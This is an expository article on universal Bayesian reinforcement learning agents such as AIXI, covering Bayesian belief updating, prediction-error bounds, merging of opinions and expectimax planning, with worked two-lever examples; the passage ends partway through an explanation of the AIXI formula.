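# Universal Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents: Belief Updating and Tractable Special Cases

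## What problem is a universal Bayesian agent meant to solve?

A universal Bayesian agent is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that starts without knowing how its environment works and has to learn while acting in it. The agent considers a large collection of possible descriptions of the environment, ideally every one that a computer program could express. It gives each description a weight, revises the weights by Bayes' rule (the rule of probability theory for updating beliefs from evidence), and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, averaged over the descriptions according to their weights. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Nobody can run AIXI on a computer, so researchers have looked for assumptions under which something like it can run.

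The model belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error from numerical rewards.

### The interaction loop

At each discrete time step, the agent performs an action and the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. The *history* is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands and data packets. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal.

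An everyday example is easier to calculate with. Someone has just moved to a new city and takes either the bus or the train to work each morning. Her action is the choice between them, her observation is what she sees on the way, and her reward is 1 if she arrives on time and 0 if she is late. After a month, her history has about twenty entries, each containing an action and the observation and reward that followed.

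A *policy* is a rule that maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. "Take the train unless it was late yesterday" is a policy. An *environment* is the counterpart on the other side of the loop: a rule that gives the probability of the next percept from the history and the latest action. Together the two fix how probable any history is. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, a policy π and an environment ν give a history of actions a and percepts e the probability

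π(a₁) · ν(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

with one factor for every action and one for every percept. Nothing here limits how far back the environment's rule may reach. Whether tomorrow's train is late may depend on something that happened on the commuter's first day.

The agent's aim is to collect reward, but over an endless future the rewards may add up to infinity, and then there is nothing to compare. *Discounting* avoids this by giving later rewards less weight. Under the usual geometric scheme, a reward k steps ahead counts γᵏ times as much as one received now, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The discounted sum from step t onward is

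(1 − γ) · (rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …)

where the factor 1 − γ merely rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1 when the rewards do. The *value* of a policy in an environment is the expectation of this sum, given the history so far. If the train is punctual nine days in ten, whatever else happens, then always taking it has a value of 0.9.

The choice of γ determines how far ahead the agent looks. At γ = 0.9, the first 29 steps carry 95 per cent of the total weight; at γ = 0.99, the first 299 do. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that there is no unique best way to trade off near and distant reward, so the designer has to choose a scheme. Once the scheme is fixed, every environment has an optimal policy, one whose value no other policy exceeds, provided that rewards are bounded and there are only finitely many possible actions and percepts.

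The loop also assumes that the agent and environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. Leike points out that this is accurate for a chess program but often false for agents in the real world, because the world contains the agent and carries out its computation. For example, a robot's processor can overheat, which affects the agent without going through its percepts.

### Why computing power is not enough

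If the agent knows its environment, finding the best policy is a matter of calculation. Hutter (2003) observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an agent with a finite lifetime has only finitely many ways to behave, so a computer with unlimited power could check them all. That would make chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has stated those problems exactly enough for a computer to solve them by brute force. Hutter proposed AIXI to provide the missing precision. It defines the AI problem mathematically, ignoring how much computation a solution would take.

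The problem is hard because the agent must act on an environment it does not know. Ignorance alone is easier to handle. Hutter's lecture slides, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, include a choice between an umbrella, with a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, and sunglasses, with a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so the best course is to minimise each day's expected loss, which means taking the umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds one in eight. The forecaster needs only good forecasts, and she sees the weather whichever item she carries.

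The commuter, however, learns about the train only on the days she takes it. If the bus is punctual in her first week, she may settle on it and never discover that the train is better. Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and it remains even with unlimited computing power.

### What ordinary reinforcement learning assumes

Most reinforcement learning research makes the problem manageable by restricting the environment. In the simplest restricted environment, the *bandit* (named after slot machines), the reward depends only on the latest action. For the commuter, this means each line has a fixed chance of being on time.

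A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is less restrictive. The next percept may depend on the latest observation and action, but on nothing earlier. Researchers call the observation a *state* because it contains everything relevant to the future. Suppose a board outside the commuter's door displays the condition of both lines, and the chance of delay depends only on the board. Last month's journeys then have no bearing on today's chance of delay once she has seen the board, but she can still learn from them, because the same displays recur and she can average over the days on which each appeared. Algorithms for MDPs typically rely on visiting every state many times.

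The agent can visit a state repeatedly only if it can get back there, so the first assumption usually comes with a second, that mistakes are recoverable. In an *ergodic* MDP, the agent reaches every state from every other in finite expected time, whatever its policy. Leike also describes a weaker condition, which requires only that each state can be reached from every other under some policy. Video games fit both assumptions fairly well. In most Atari games, the last four screen images together contain nearly everything that matters, and a player who loses starts again.

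Outside arcade games, the state is often hidden. In Leike's example, a supermarket shopper cannot see which items are missing at home and has to remember. The standard model for such cases is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which a hidden state changes in Markov fashion and the agent receives percepts whose probabilities depend on that state. The commuter, for example, might face an unannounced shortage of drivers that makes late trains come in runs. She can infer little from one delay but may suspect a cause after three in a row.

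Any environment can be written as a POMDP if the entire history counts as the state. But an agent lives through only one history, which keeps growing, so no state ever occurs twice, and an agent that learns by averaging over repeated visits to a state has nothing to average.

Dropping recoverability is worse, because some mistakes then become permanent. A robot that drives off a cliff cannot learn from the experience, and a commuter fired after her third late arrival cannot apply what she learned to the next morning's commute. Researchers call such dead ends *traps*. *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence* identifies them as the source of the difficulty in active learning, at least for countable classes of environments. Suppose an agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of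 0, with no way back. Whichever door a policy opens, there is a version of the environment in which it receives no reward from then on.

Without these two assumptions, it is no longer obvious what the agent should aim for. Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of a given class, but deliberately leaves open how much reward in one environment is worth sacrificing for reward in another. The wider scope also makes analysis harder, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) acknowledges that guarantees of good performance are hard to prove for agents that cannot rely on the Markov property.

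### The Bayesian proposal

A Bayesian agent starts with a *model class*, a countable set of candidate environments, and gives each one a positive prior weight. (A set is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends.) After every percept, the agent raises the weights of the environments that made the percept likely and lowers the weights of those that made it unlikely. To choose an action, it averages the candidates according to their current weights and follows a policy with the highest value in that average, called the *mixture*.

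The agent's weights on the possible environments determine how to trade reward in one environment against reward in another, which the general problem left open. They also let the agent plan with a known environment, the weighted mixture, in place of the unknown true one. The agent can in principle calculate this mixture even though it cannot see the true environment. The commuter who suspects either an unreliable train or a temporary shortage of drivers does not need to decide between the two explanations. She plans for both, in proportion to how plausible each now looks, and if another ride would help her tell them apart, she counts the benefit to later mornings as a reason to take it.

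Choosing between the two doors is still a gamble. The agent uses the weights to choose, so it will take the wrong door if they favour it.

*Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* assumes only that the true environment belongs to some known class, which need not be enormous. It is hard to be sure that this assumption, called *realizability*, holds. If the commuter considers only models with a fixed chance of delay, but the delays actually follow a driver shortage, her class does not contain the true environment. A larger class makes this less likely but makes the computation harder.

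### Programs as candidate environments

AIXI extends the class of environments about as far as possible. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory, and a *universal* Turing machine can run the program of any other. An environment is computable if some program can calculate its probabilities. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so we can list them, which means the class of computable environments is countable. AIXI's class is slightly larger because it also includes environments whose probabilities a program can only approach from below.

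Leike argues that the real world probably belongs to the class of computable environments, because the current theories of quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable and a physical system of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. Genewein and colleagues call the conjecture that the world is computable widely accepted, though they mention the physicist Roger Penrose as a dissenter. Computability is a weak assumption compared with the Markov property.

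An infinite list of candidates cannot have equal weights, because the weights must add up to no more than one. One way to assign unequal weights is by program length. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed universal machine. A million zeros have a short description ("print 0 a million times"), but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The *universal prior* gives an environment a weight of about 2 to the power of minus K, so each extra bit halves the weight, and ten extra bits reduce it to roughly a thousandth.

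Hutter's slides illustrate the idea with a number puzzle. The series 1, 2, 3, 4 continues with 5 if the i-th term is i. It continues with 29 if the i-th term is i⁴ − 10i³ + 35i² − 49i + 24, which fits the first four terms equally well. Most people answer 5. An agent with a universal prior keeps both rules but gives the shorter one more weight, which combines Occam's preference for simple explanations with the Greek philosopher Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits. The Kolmogorov complexity K is not computable. Switching from one universal machine to another changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between them.

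### From Solomonoff to AIXI

The prior was developed before the agent. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who took part in the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth that gave artificial intelligence its name, first published the idea in a technical report in February 1960, according to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the New Probability*. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) sets out several models of prediction, one of which derives the prior probability of a sequence from the lengths of the inputs that make a universal Turing machine print it. According to its abstract, the paper contains few rigorous results. Unlike Solomonoff, who was interested in predicting what comes next, the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov was interested in how much information a string contains. He arrived at the complexity measure independently and published it in 1965.

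Solomonoff's theory covers prediction but not action. Hutter extended it to action in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He took the formula for the best behaviour in a known environment and replaced the true environment with a universal mixture. He called the result AIξ, after the Greek letter xi that stands for the mixture, and by 2003 was writing it as AIXI. His book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* followed in 2005. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a textbook on the theory that adds two decades of later work, including approximations that readers can program themselves.

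Kim and Lee use "AIXI" for the optimal policy for a mixture over any countable class. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) calls that general agent AIξ and reserves AIXI for the broadest class with the universal prior. The narrower usage is worth keeping because it distinguishes AIXI, which no computer can run, from Bayes-optimal agents that can run on a laptop, such as one that chooses among three candidate bandits over a few dozen steps.

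Hutter claimed in 2000 that there were strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Leike's thesis disputed this by showing that an unlucky choice of prior can make AIXI behave very badly. Leike concluded that AIXI describes strong AI in the abstract and should not be used as a plan for building it, and added that neural networks easily outperformed approximations of AIXI. The 2024 textbook still calls AIXI the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the same phrase for the single-agent case, but warns that with a bad prior AIXI may never come to act optimally.

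The two positions are closer than they sound. By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI when the expectation weights environments by the universal prior. The definition doesn't establish whether those weights are the right ones.

Researchers in 2026 treat AIXI as a theoretical limit. Genewein and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that includes Hutter, place it at the far end of a scale of machine intelligence, a point that real systems can approach but never reach. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own for an engineer to build a modern engine, and they concede that the theory has contributed little to recent progress in AI. They still draw a rough recipe from it, which is to train as general a predictor as possible on data from a wide range of tasks and then add explicit planning. They leave open how closely today's AI agents follow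 that recipe.

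## How does the agent update its beliefs about its environment?

After every percept, the agent multiplies the weight of each environment in its model class by the probability the environment assigned to that percept, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. If the true environment is in the class, this rule limits how wrong the agent's predictions can be over its lifetime. The limit depends only on the true environment's initial weight, but it applies only to the actions the agent actually takes.

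### The mixture

Suppose the agent has performed the actions a₁, …, aₙ. An environment ν gives the percepts e₁, …, eₙ the probability

ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · … · ν(eₙ | a₁e₁…aₙ)

Statisticians call this number the *likelihood* of ν. The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which are inputs to the environment. If ν has prior weight w(ν), the mixture is the weighted sum of the likelihoods:

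ξ(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₙ ‖ a₁…aₙ)

The sum runs over every environment in the class. Choosing the weights is a separate problem. The mixture is like a lottery held once, before the first step, that picks an environment at random with probabilities equal to the prior weights. The agent then stays in that environment permanently. ξ gives the probability of the percepts for someone who does not know which environment was drawn.

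Veness, Ng and colleagues prove in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2010) that the mixture is itself an environment, so the agent can plan with it. Under each candidate, the probabilities of all sequences that extend the percepts so far by one percept add up to the probability of the percepts so far, and a weighted average of candidates has the same property.

### One step of updating

Write h for a history, and ν(h) and ξ(h) for the probabilities that ν and ξ give to the percepts in h when the agent performs the actions in h. Bayes' rule gives the posterior weight of ν after h:

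w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / ξ(h)

Now the agent performs an action a. To find the mixture's probability for the next percept e, divide the probability of the longer history by that of the shorter one:

ξ(e | h, a) = ξ(hae) / ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) · ν(h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a)

The agent's prediction is thus the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by its current beliefs. Once it sees e, it applies the posterior formula to the longer history, and everything from before this step collects into the old posterior weight:

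w(ν | hae) = w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a) / ξ(e | h, a)

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a thesis that accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, states the update in this form. A candidate gains weight exactly when it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did. An agent with a finite class can store one running likelihood per candidate, so the number of operations per update is proportional to the size of the class.

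Multiplying the one-step predictions together gives back the mixture. Each prediction is a ratio ξ(longer history) / ξ(shorter history), so each denominator in the product cancels the numerator before it, leaving only ξ of the full history. The lottery picture and the step-by-step picture therefore describe the same agent. This works only if the agent updates the weights at each step. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, warns that reusing the prior weights at every step generally gives a different model, because the prior is over whole environments.

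### Two levers

An agent faces two levers, left and right, each of which either gives a reward or doesn't. It considers three possible environments. In A, the left lever gives a reward with probability 0.8 and the right with probability 0.2. In B, these probabilities are reversed, and in C, both are 0.5. The prior weights are 1/2 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

Before the first pull, the agent's predicted chance that left pays is

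1/2 · 0.8 + 1/4 · 0.2 + 1/4 · 0.5 = 0.575

The agent pulls left and gets a reward. The weight of A becomes 0.4 / 0.575, or about 0.696, while B drops to 0.05 / 0.575, or about 0.087, and C to 0.125 / 0.575, or about 0.217. The agent pulls left again and gets no reward. The mixture assigned this outcome a probability of about 0.317, so the weight of A falls to 0.696 · 0.2 / 0.317, or about 0.438, and the weights of B and C rise.

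| After | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chance that left pays | Chance that right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pulls | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.575 | 0.425 |
| Left pays | 0.696 | 0.087 | 0.217 | 0.683 | 0.317 |
| Left then fails | 0.438 | 0.219 | 0.342 | 0.566 | 0.434 |

After one success and one failure, A is again twice as likely as B, as it was at the start, because both give this pair of results a probability of 0.16. C gives the pair a probability of 0.25, so its weight has grown and theirs have shrunk.

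The two one-step predictions also satisfy the product rule. Their product is 0.575 · 0.317, or about 0.1825, and the mixture formula gives 1/2 · 0.16 + 1/4 · 0.16 + 1/4 · 0.25 = 0.1825. An agent that kept using its prior weights would have given the same two results a probability of 0.575 · 0.425, or about 0.244.

Before each pull, the agent's expected posterior weight for A equals its current weight. If the first pull had failed, the weight of A would have dropped to 0.1 / 0.425, about 0.235, instead of rising to 0.696. Averaging these two weights by the agent's predicted probability of each outcome gives 0.575 · 0.696 + 0.425 · 0.235 = 0.5, which is the prior weight. The same holds for any candidate at any step. Leike uses this property to show that each posterior weight converges with probability one when the true environment is in the class.

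None of the three candidates can drop out, because each gives every result a positive probability. If a candidate gives probability zero to something that then happens, its weight becomes zero and stays zero, since later updates only multiply it. Aslanides compares this to the philosopher Karl Popper's picture of science, in which observations refute conjectures. Bayes' rule extends this picture to candidates that a percept makes less likely but doesn't rule out.

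### Why the agent's own actions are not evidence

A history contains actions as well as percepts, so one might expect the actions to move the weights too. They don't. The probability of the whole history under a policy π in an environment ν is π(h) · ν(h), where π(h) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to each action. Bayes' rule applied to the whole history gives

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · π(h) · ν(h) / Σ w(ρ) · π(h) · ρ(h)

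where the sum runs over every environment ρ in the class. The factor π(h) appears in every term and cancels. It is the same for all candidates because the policy depends only on the history and has no access to the identity of the true environment.

The agent still needs to know which action it took. If it didn't know it had pulled the left lever, it couldn't tell whether to compare the payout with 0.8 or 0.2. But its weights don't change until it sees the result. Similarly, the commuter from earlier learns about the train from its punctuality, not from her decision to take it.

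The cancellation fails if whoever chose the actions knew something that the history leaves out. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows the prize's location always opens the right box, so an observer can correctly infer the location from the expert's choice alone. If a model learns the joint distribution of the expert's choices and their results, and then has to choose a box without being told where the prize is, it picks at random. If it then treats its own pick as evidence of the prize's location, as it would the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to having found the prize, although the true probability is still one half.

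Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They remedy it by treating the model's own actions as interventions, so the posterior formula omits the probability of the action and keeps only the probability of the percept. They add that reinforcement learning normally does this already, because it treats actions as inputs rather than random variables. The universal Bayesian agent avoids the delusion for the same reason.

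Some researchers deliberately put the actions back into the belief update to model an agent that is part of the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* contrasts an agent that assumes two separate programs, one for itself and one for its environment, with an agent that assumes a single program generates both. The single-program agent's candidate programs may assign different probabilities to its actions, so taking an action can change the candidates' weights.

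In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) show that this can damage learning. In their example, the environment returns the agent's latest action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the single-program mixture gives to the correct rewards falls towards zero as the sequence grows, whereas the ordinary universal mixture always gives them at least a fixed positive probability. No program can compute these sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own policy would ever produce one. They also prove that rescaling the predictions to add up to one restores learning in deterministic environments. This example is a reason to keep actions out of the evidence where possible, but it does not show that such an agent would fail in practice.

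### How much error the agent can make

Assume from here on that the true environment, μ, is in the class and has prior weight w. The simplest case is a deterministic μ, where each action has only one possible result. Suppose the agent always guesses the percept that the mixture makes most probable. If the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2, while μ gave it probability 1, so the update at least doubles the weight of μ. Correct guesses never lower that weight, and it cannot exceed 1, so an agent that starts with w = 2⁻²⁰ makes at most 20 wrong guesses, however long it runs. Leike gives the same bound, log₂(1/w), for predicting a sequence without acting.

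When the environment is random, we can measure how far the mixture's probabilities are from the true ones. Counting wrong guesses is no use, because even someone who knew μ would often guess wrong. Veness and colleagues give the full proof, which is short and adapted from Hutter's book.

It starts from *dominance*. The mixture is a sum of terms that are zero or positive, and one of those terms is w · μ(h). Therefore, for every history,

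ξ(h) ≥ w · μ(h)

The mixture may consider what happens less probable than μ does, but by a factor of no more than 1/w.

Next, fix the agent's actions or its policy and compare the two distributions over the first n percepts. Their KL divergence is the average, under the true environment, of ln(μ(h) / ξ(h)). Dominance makes the ratio at most 1/w in every history, so the average of its logarithm obeys the same limit:

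Dₙ = E[ln(μ(h) / ξ(h))] ≤ ln(1/w)

Both μ(h) and ξ(h) are products of one-step predictions, and the logarithm turns products into sums. Dₙ is therefore the sum, over the n steps, of the expected divergence between the two predictions for the next percept. The last ingredient is an inequality that holds for any two probability distributions y and z:

Σ (yᵢ − zᵢ)² ≤ Σ yᵢ · ln(yᵢ / zᵢ)

Applying it at each step replaces the divergences by squared errors, and the result is

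Σₜ E[ Σₑ (μ(e | h, a) − ξ(e | h, a))² ] ≤ ln(1/w)

where h is the history before step t, and a is the action at step t. Since n does not appear on the right, the bound covers an infinite lifetime.

The posterior formula explains why the mixture's total expected prediction error is finite. By this formula, μ(h) / ξ(h) is the factor by which the weight of the true environment μ has grown from its prior value w. The weight grows on average whenever the mixture ξ predicts worse than μ, but it cannot exceed 1.

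If the true environment has weight w = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, the total expected squared error is at most 20 · ln 2, about 13.9. Each lever pull has two possible results, so a predicted chance that is off by 0.1 adds 2 · 0.1² = 0.02 to the total. The expected number of pulls on which the prediction is off by at least 0.1 is then at most about 693. If A is the true environment in the lever example, its weight is 1/2 and the limit is about 35.

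The bound depends only logarithmically on w. Veness and colleagues note that under the universal prior, the bound for a computable environment becomes K(μ) · ln 2. Each additional bit in the environment's shortest program therefore raises the bound on the error by only about 0.69.

The bound limits the total error but not when it occurs. Aslanides mentions the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. Until then, no observation can distinguish it from the hypothesis that they stay green, so the two keep the relative weights the prior gave them. If the emeralds do turn blue, an agent that gave that hypothesis little weight will predict almost perfectly until Tuesday and then be badly wrong.

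Dominance also gives a guarantee that holds without averaging or assuming a true environment. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) states it for predicting a sequence of bits, where the *log loss* of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On every sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any candidate by at most log(1/w), where w is the candidate's prior weight. The same one-line proof works for percepts that follow a given sequence of actions.

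In the lever example, the mixture's loss after one success and one failure is about 2.45 bits, against 2.64 for A and 2 for C. The mixture's loss is 0.45 bits more than C's, and the difference can never exceed 2 bits because C started with a weight of 1/4. If all the candidates predict badly, however, the mixture may too. If the true environment is outside the class, the error bound has an additional term for the candidates' distance from it.

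### Merging with the truth

The squared-error bound covers only predictions of the next percept. An agent that plans ahead also needs sound probabilities for long stretches of the future, which a theorem proved by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962 addresses. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* introduces the theorem with the question of whether two people with different prior beliefs will come to agree if they watch the same data indefinitely.

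The theorem requires *absolute continuity*, which means that any event to which the forecaster gives probability zero must also have true probability zero. Under this condition, with true probability one, the largest gap between the forecaster's probability and the true probability of an event shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. The gap is taken over all events that concern the entire infinite future, including "left will pay at least 60 times in the next 100 pulls" and "left will pay infinitely often".

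Dominance implies absolute continuity, since w · μ cannot be positive where ξ is zero. So if the agent follows any fixed policy in any environment from its class, its predictions merge with the true ones.

Absolute continuity is a weaker condition than dominance, as one of Leike's examples shows. A coin lands heads with probability 2/3 until the first tails, after which it is fair. A forecaster believes that it is fair throughout. The forecaster's probability for a run of n heads is (3/4)ⁿ times the true one, so no fixed w satisfies the dominance inequality. But the run ends with probability 1, and the forecaster's predictions are correct from then on, so absolute continuity still holds.

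The Blackwell-Dubins merging theorem guarantees that the gap between the agent's predictions and the true probabilities eventually vanishes, but it doesn't give a rate. The squared-error bound gives a number that an engineer could use, at least in principle.

Merging in the full sense can also be impossible when there are uncountably many candidates. Suppose a lever's chance of paying could be any number r between 0 and 1. Laplace's rule predicts roughly the frequency seen so far, and its probabilities for the next few results approach the true ones for every r. But no forecaster can merge in the full sense for every r. The event "the long-run frequency is exactly r" has true probability one, but a forecaster can give positive probability to only countably many such events, because they exclude one another. For every other r, the forecaster gives the event probability zero at the start and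 can never raise it. With a countable model class, the agent avoids this problem by giving each member a positive weight.

### Only along the actions taken

The error bound sums the squared prediction errors for the action the agent takes at each step, and the merging theorem compares predictions under the same policy, the one the agent follows. Neither result covers what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

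Suppose the lever example has a fourth environment, D, in which left pays with probability 0.8, as in A, but right pays with probability 0.9. D is the true environment, A starts with ten times D's weight, and the agent only ever pulls left. Every result multiplies the weights of A and D by the same factor. After enough pulls, the weights of B and C are close to zero, but A still has ten times D's weight. The agent's prediction for left has converged to the correct 0.8, but its prediction for right has converged to (10 · 0.2 + 0.9) / 11, or about 0.26, when the true chance is 0.9.

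This violates neither theorem. The agent assigns most of its belief to a false environment, but its predictions for its own future have still merged with the truth, because A and D make the same predictions about everything that an agent pulling only left will ever see.

Suwandi gives a similar example for a learned predictor, which approximates the mixture. In training, the agent always takes a safe action that gives a reward half the time, and the predictor learns that probability exactly. But it predicts that an untried action gives a reward with probability 1/10, when the true probability is 9/10. An agent that trusts the predictor keeps choosing the safe action and gives up 0.4 in expected reward each time. More training data of the same kind cannot correct the mistake, because the training error is already zero.

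The agent can sometimes learn about an action without taking it. In the original example, one success on the left lever lowered the predicted chance of success on the right from 0.425 to 0.317, because among A, B and C, the right lever is bad wherever the left is good. This pattern came from the choice of candidates, and pulling the left lever could not have tested it. D doesn't fit the pattern, and if it is added to the class, the agent can distinguish it from A only by pulling the right lever.

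Pulling the right arm would quickly distinguish A from D. A success on that arm is 4.5 times as probable in D as in A, so one success would cut the odds in favour of A from 10 to 1 to about 2.2 to 1, and a second would make D more likely than A. Whether the agent ever makes those pulls depends on how it uses its beliefs to choose actions.

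## How do its beliefs determine its actions?

The agent follows the policy with the highest value in the mixture ξ. That value is an average over the candidate environments. After a history h, a policy π has the value

V(π, ξ | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h)

where V(π, ν | h) is the policy's value in environment ν. Leike proves this identity. The agent must use a single policy for all the candidates because it cannot see which one it is in. But a policy can react to percepts, so the same policy may lead to different behaviour in different environments.

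Suppose a safe lever pays 0.5 on every pull. A second, unknown lever either always pays 1 or never pays anything, and the agent gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. Rewards add up without discounting. With one step left, the agent pulls the safe lever, because the unknown lever's expected reward is only 0.4.

With two steps left, the agent can try the unknown lever, pull it again if it gives a reward, and switch to the safe lever if it doesn't. This policy earns 2 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second, so its value is 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 1.1. Two safe pulls earn only 1.0, so the agent explores.

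### Working backwards

Comparing policies one by one is infeasible for longer problems. With two actions, two possible percepts and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies, because a policy must specify an action for each of the 1,023 percept sequences the agent might have seen before choosing.

It is much quicker to start from the last step. For every history that could have occurred by then, the agent finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then moves back one step and uses these results to compare the actions there, and so on to the present. In a formula,

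V*(h) = max(a) Σ(e) ξ(e | h, a) · [r + V*(hae)]

where the brackets after max and Σ show what each ranges over, r is the reward in the percept e, and V* is zero when no steps remain. The maximum selects the agent's best action, and the sum averages over the possible percepts. Over several steps the two operations alternate, which gives the method its name, *expectimax*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compares it to minimax, the game-playing procedure that assumes the opponent's best reply instead of averaging over replies.

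In the lever example, the agent would expect 1 from its last pull if the unknown lever paid on the first pull, and 0.5 if it failed. Pulling the unknown lever first is therefore worth 0.4 · (1 + 1) + 0.6 · (0 + 0.5) = 1.1. Pulling the safe lever first is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0, because it leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged.

The maxima and sums have to follow the order of events. If the agent had to fix both pulls in advance, it would do best to play safe twice, for an expected reward of 1.0. If it learned before the first pull which environment it was in, it would expect 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 1 = 1.4. The correct value, 1.1, lies in between because the agent chooses its first action before seeing the result and its second action afterwards. Leike proves that the highest value achievable in a mixture never exceeds the weighted average of the highest values achievable in its members, so knowing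 the true environment from the start can never lower the agent's expected reward.

### When exploring pays

Pulling the unknown lever first lowers the immediate expected reward by 0.1 but raises the expected reward of the next pull from 0.5 to 0.4 · 1 + 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.7. This gain of 0.2 is the *value of information* of the first pull, and here it exceeds the 0.1 loss.

If the probability that the lever gives a reward is only 0.3, the expected loss from trying it rises to 0.2 and the expected gain falls to 0.15, so the agent does not explore with two steps left, but it would with three.

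| Probability that the unknown lever pays | Steps left | Value of trying it first | Value of playing safe throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.60 | 1.50 |

In general, with n steps left, the agent tries the unknown lever if the probability that it pays is above 1/(n + 1). With ten steps left, a chance of one in ten is enough. Under geometric discounting over an endless future, the threshold is (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which for γ = 0.9 is 1/11, the same as with ten steps left. Whether the agent explores therefore depends on both its prior and its horizon. If the probability starts below the threshold, the agent never pulls the unknown lever, because it learns nothing from safe pulls and the threshold rises as the steps run out. An agent of this kind can therefore explore too little in the long run.

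Many reinforcement learning algorithms add a bonus for novelty to make the agent explore. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI needs no bonus, because an exploratory action already has a high value if what it reveals is likely to bring more reward later. Once AIXI is certain enough about its environment, it stops exploring. It also has no reason to reduce its uncertainty about distracting or irrelevant parts of the environment, and *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the same point about optimal exploration in general. If a third lever paid 0.2 and displayed a random number, the agent would never pull it, however unpredictable the number.

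Aslanides ran agents that seek unpredictable percepts instead of reward, and they became so fixated on a source of noise that they stopped exploring their maze. Another experiment shows how much the model class matters. The agent had to find the single reward dispenser in a ten-by-ten grid. If its candidate models differed only in the dispenser's location, it knew which one was correct once it found the dispenser. An agent that modelled every tile separately learned nothing about the other tiles from finding the dispenser, so it kept exploring and collected less reward.

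In one of these experiments, set in a random grid world, the Bayesian agent earned clearly less reward than two of the agents that seek unpredictability, and Aslanides had no good explanation. This result does not contradict the definition of Bayes-optimality, because the definition concerns exact planning and reward averaged over the prior, while the software planned approximately and was tested on a single grid.

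### AIXI in one line

For AIXI, the mixture contains every program, and the agent lives for m steps. Hutter writes its action at step k as

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here o and r are the observation and reward in each percept. The formula is easiest to read from right to left, as the blog post *intuitive explanation of aixi* recommends.

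- **2^(−ℓ(q))** is the weight of a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long.
- **The sum over q** covers the programs that print exactly the percepts o₁r₁…oₘrₘ when the universal Turing machine U runs them on the actions a₁…aₘ. The percepts before step k are the ones the agent has actually received, and the rest belong to one imagined future. A program that gets the past wrong drops out, and this is how AIXI learns.
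- **[rₖ + … + rₘ]** is the total reward in that imagined future. Past rewards are missing because no action can change them.
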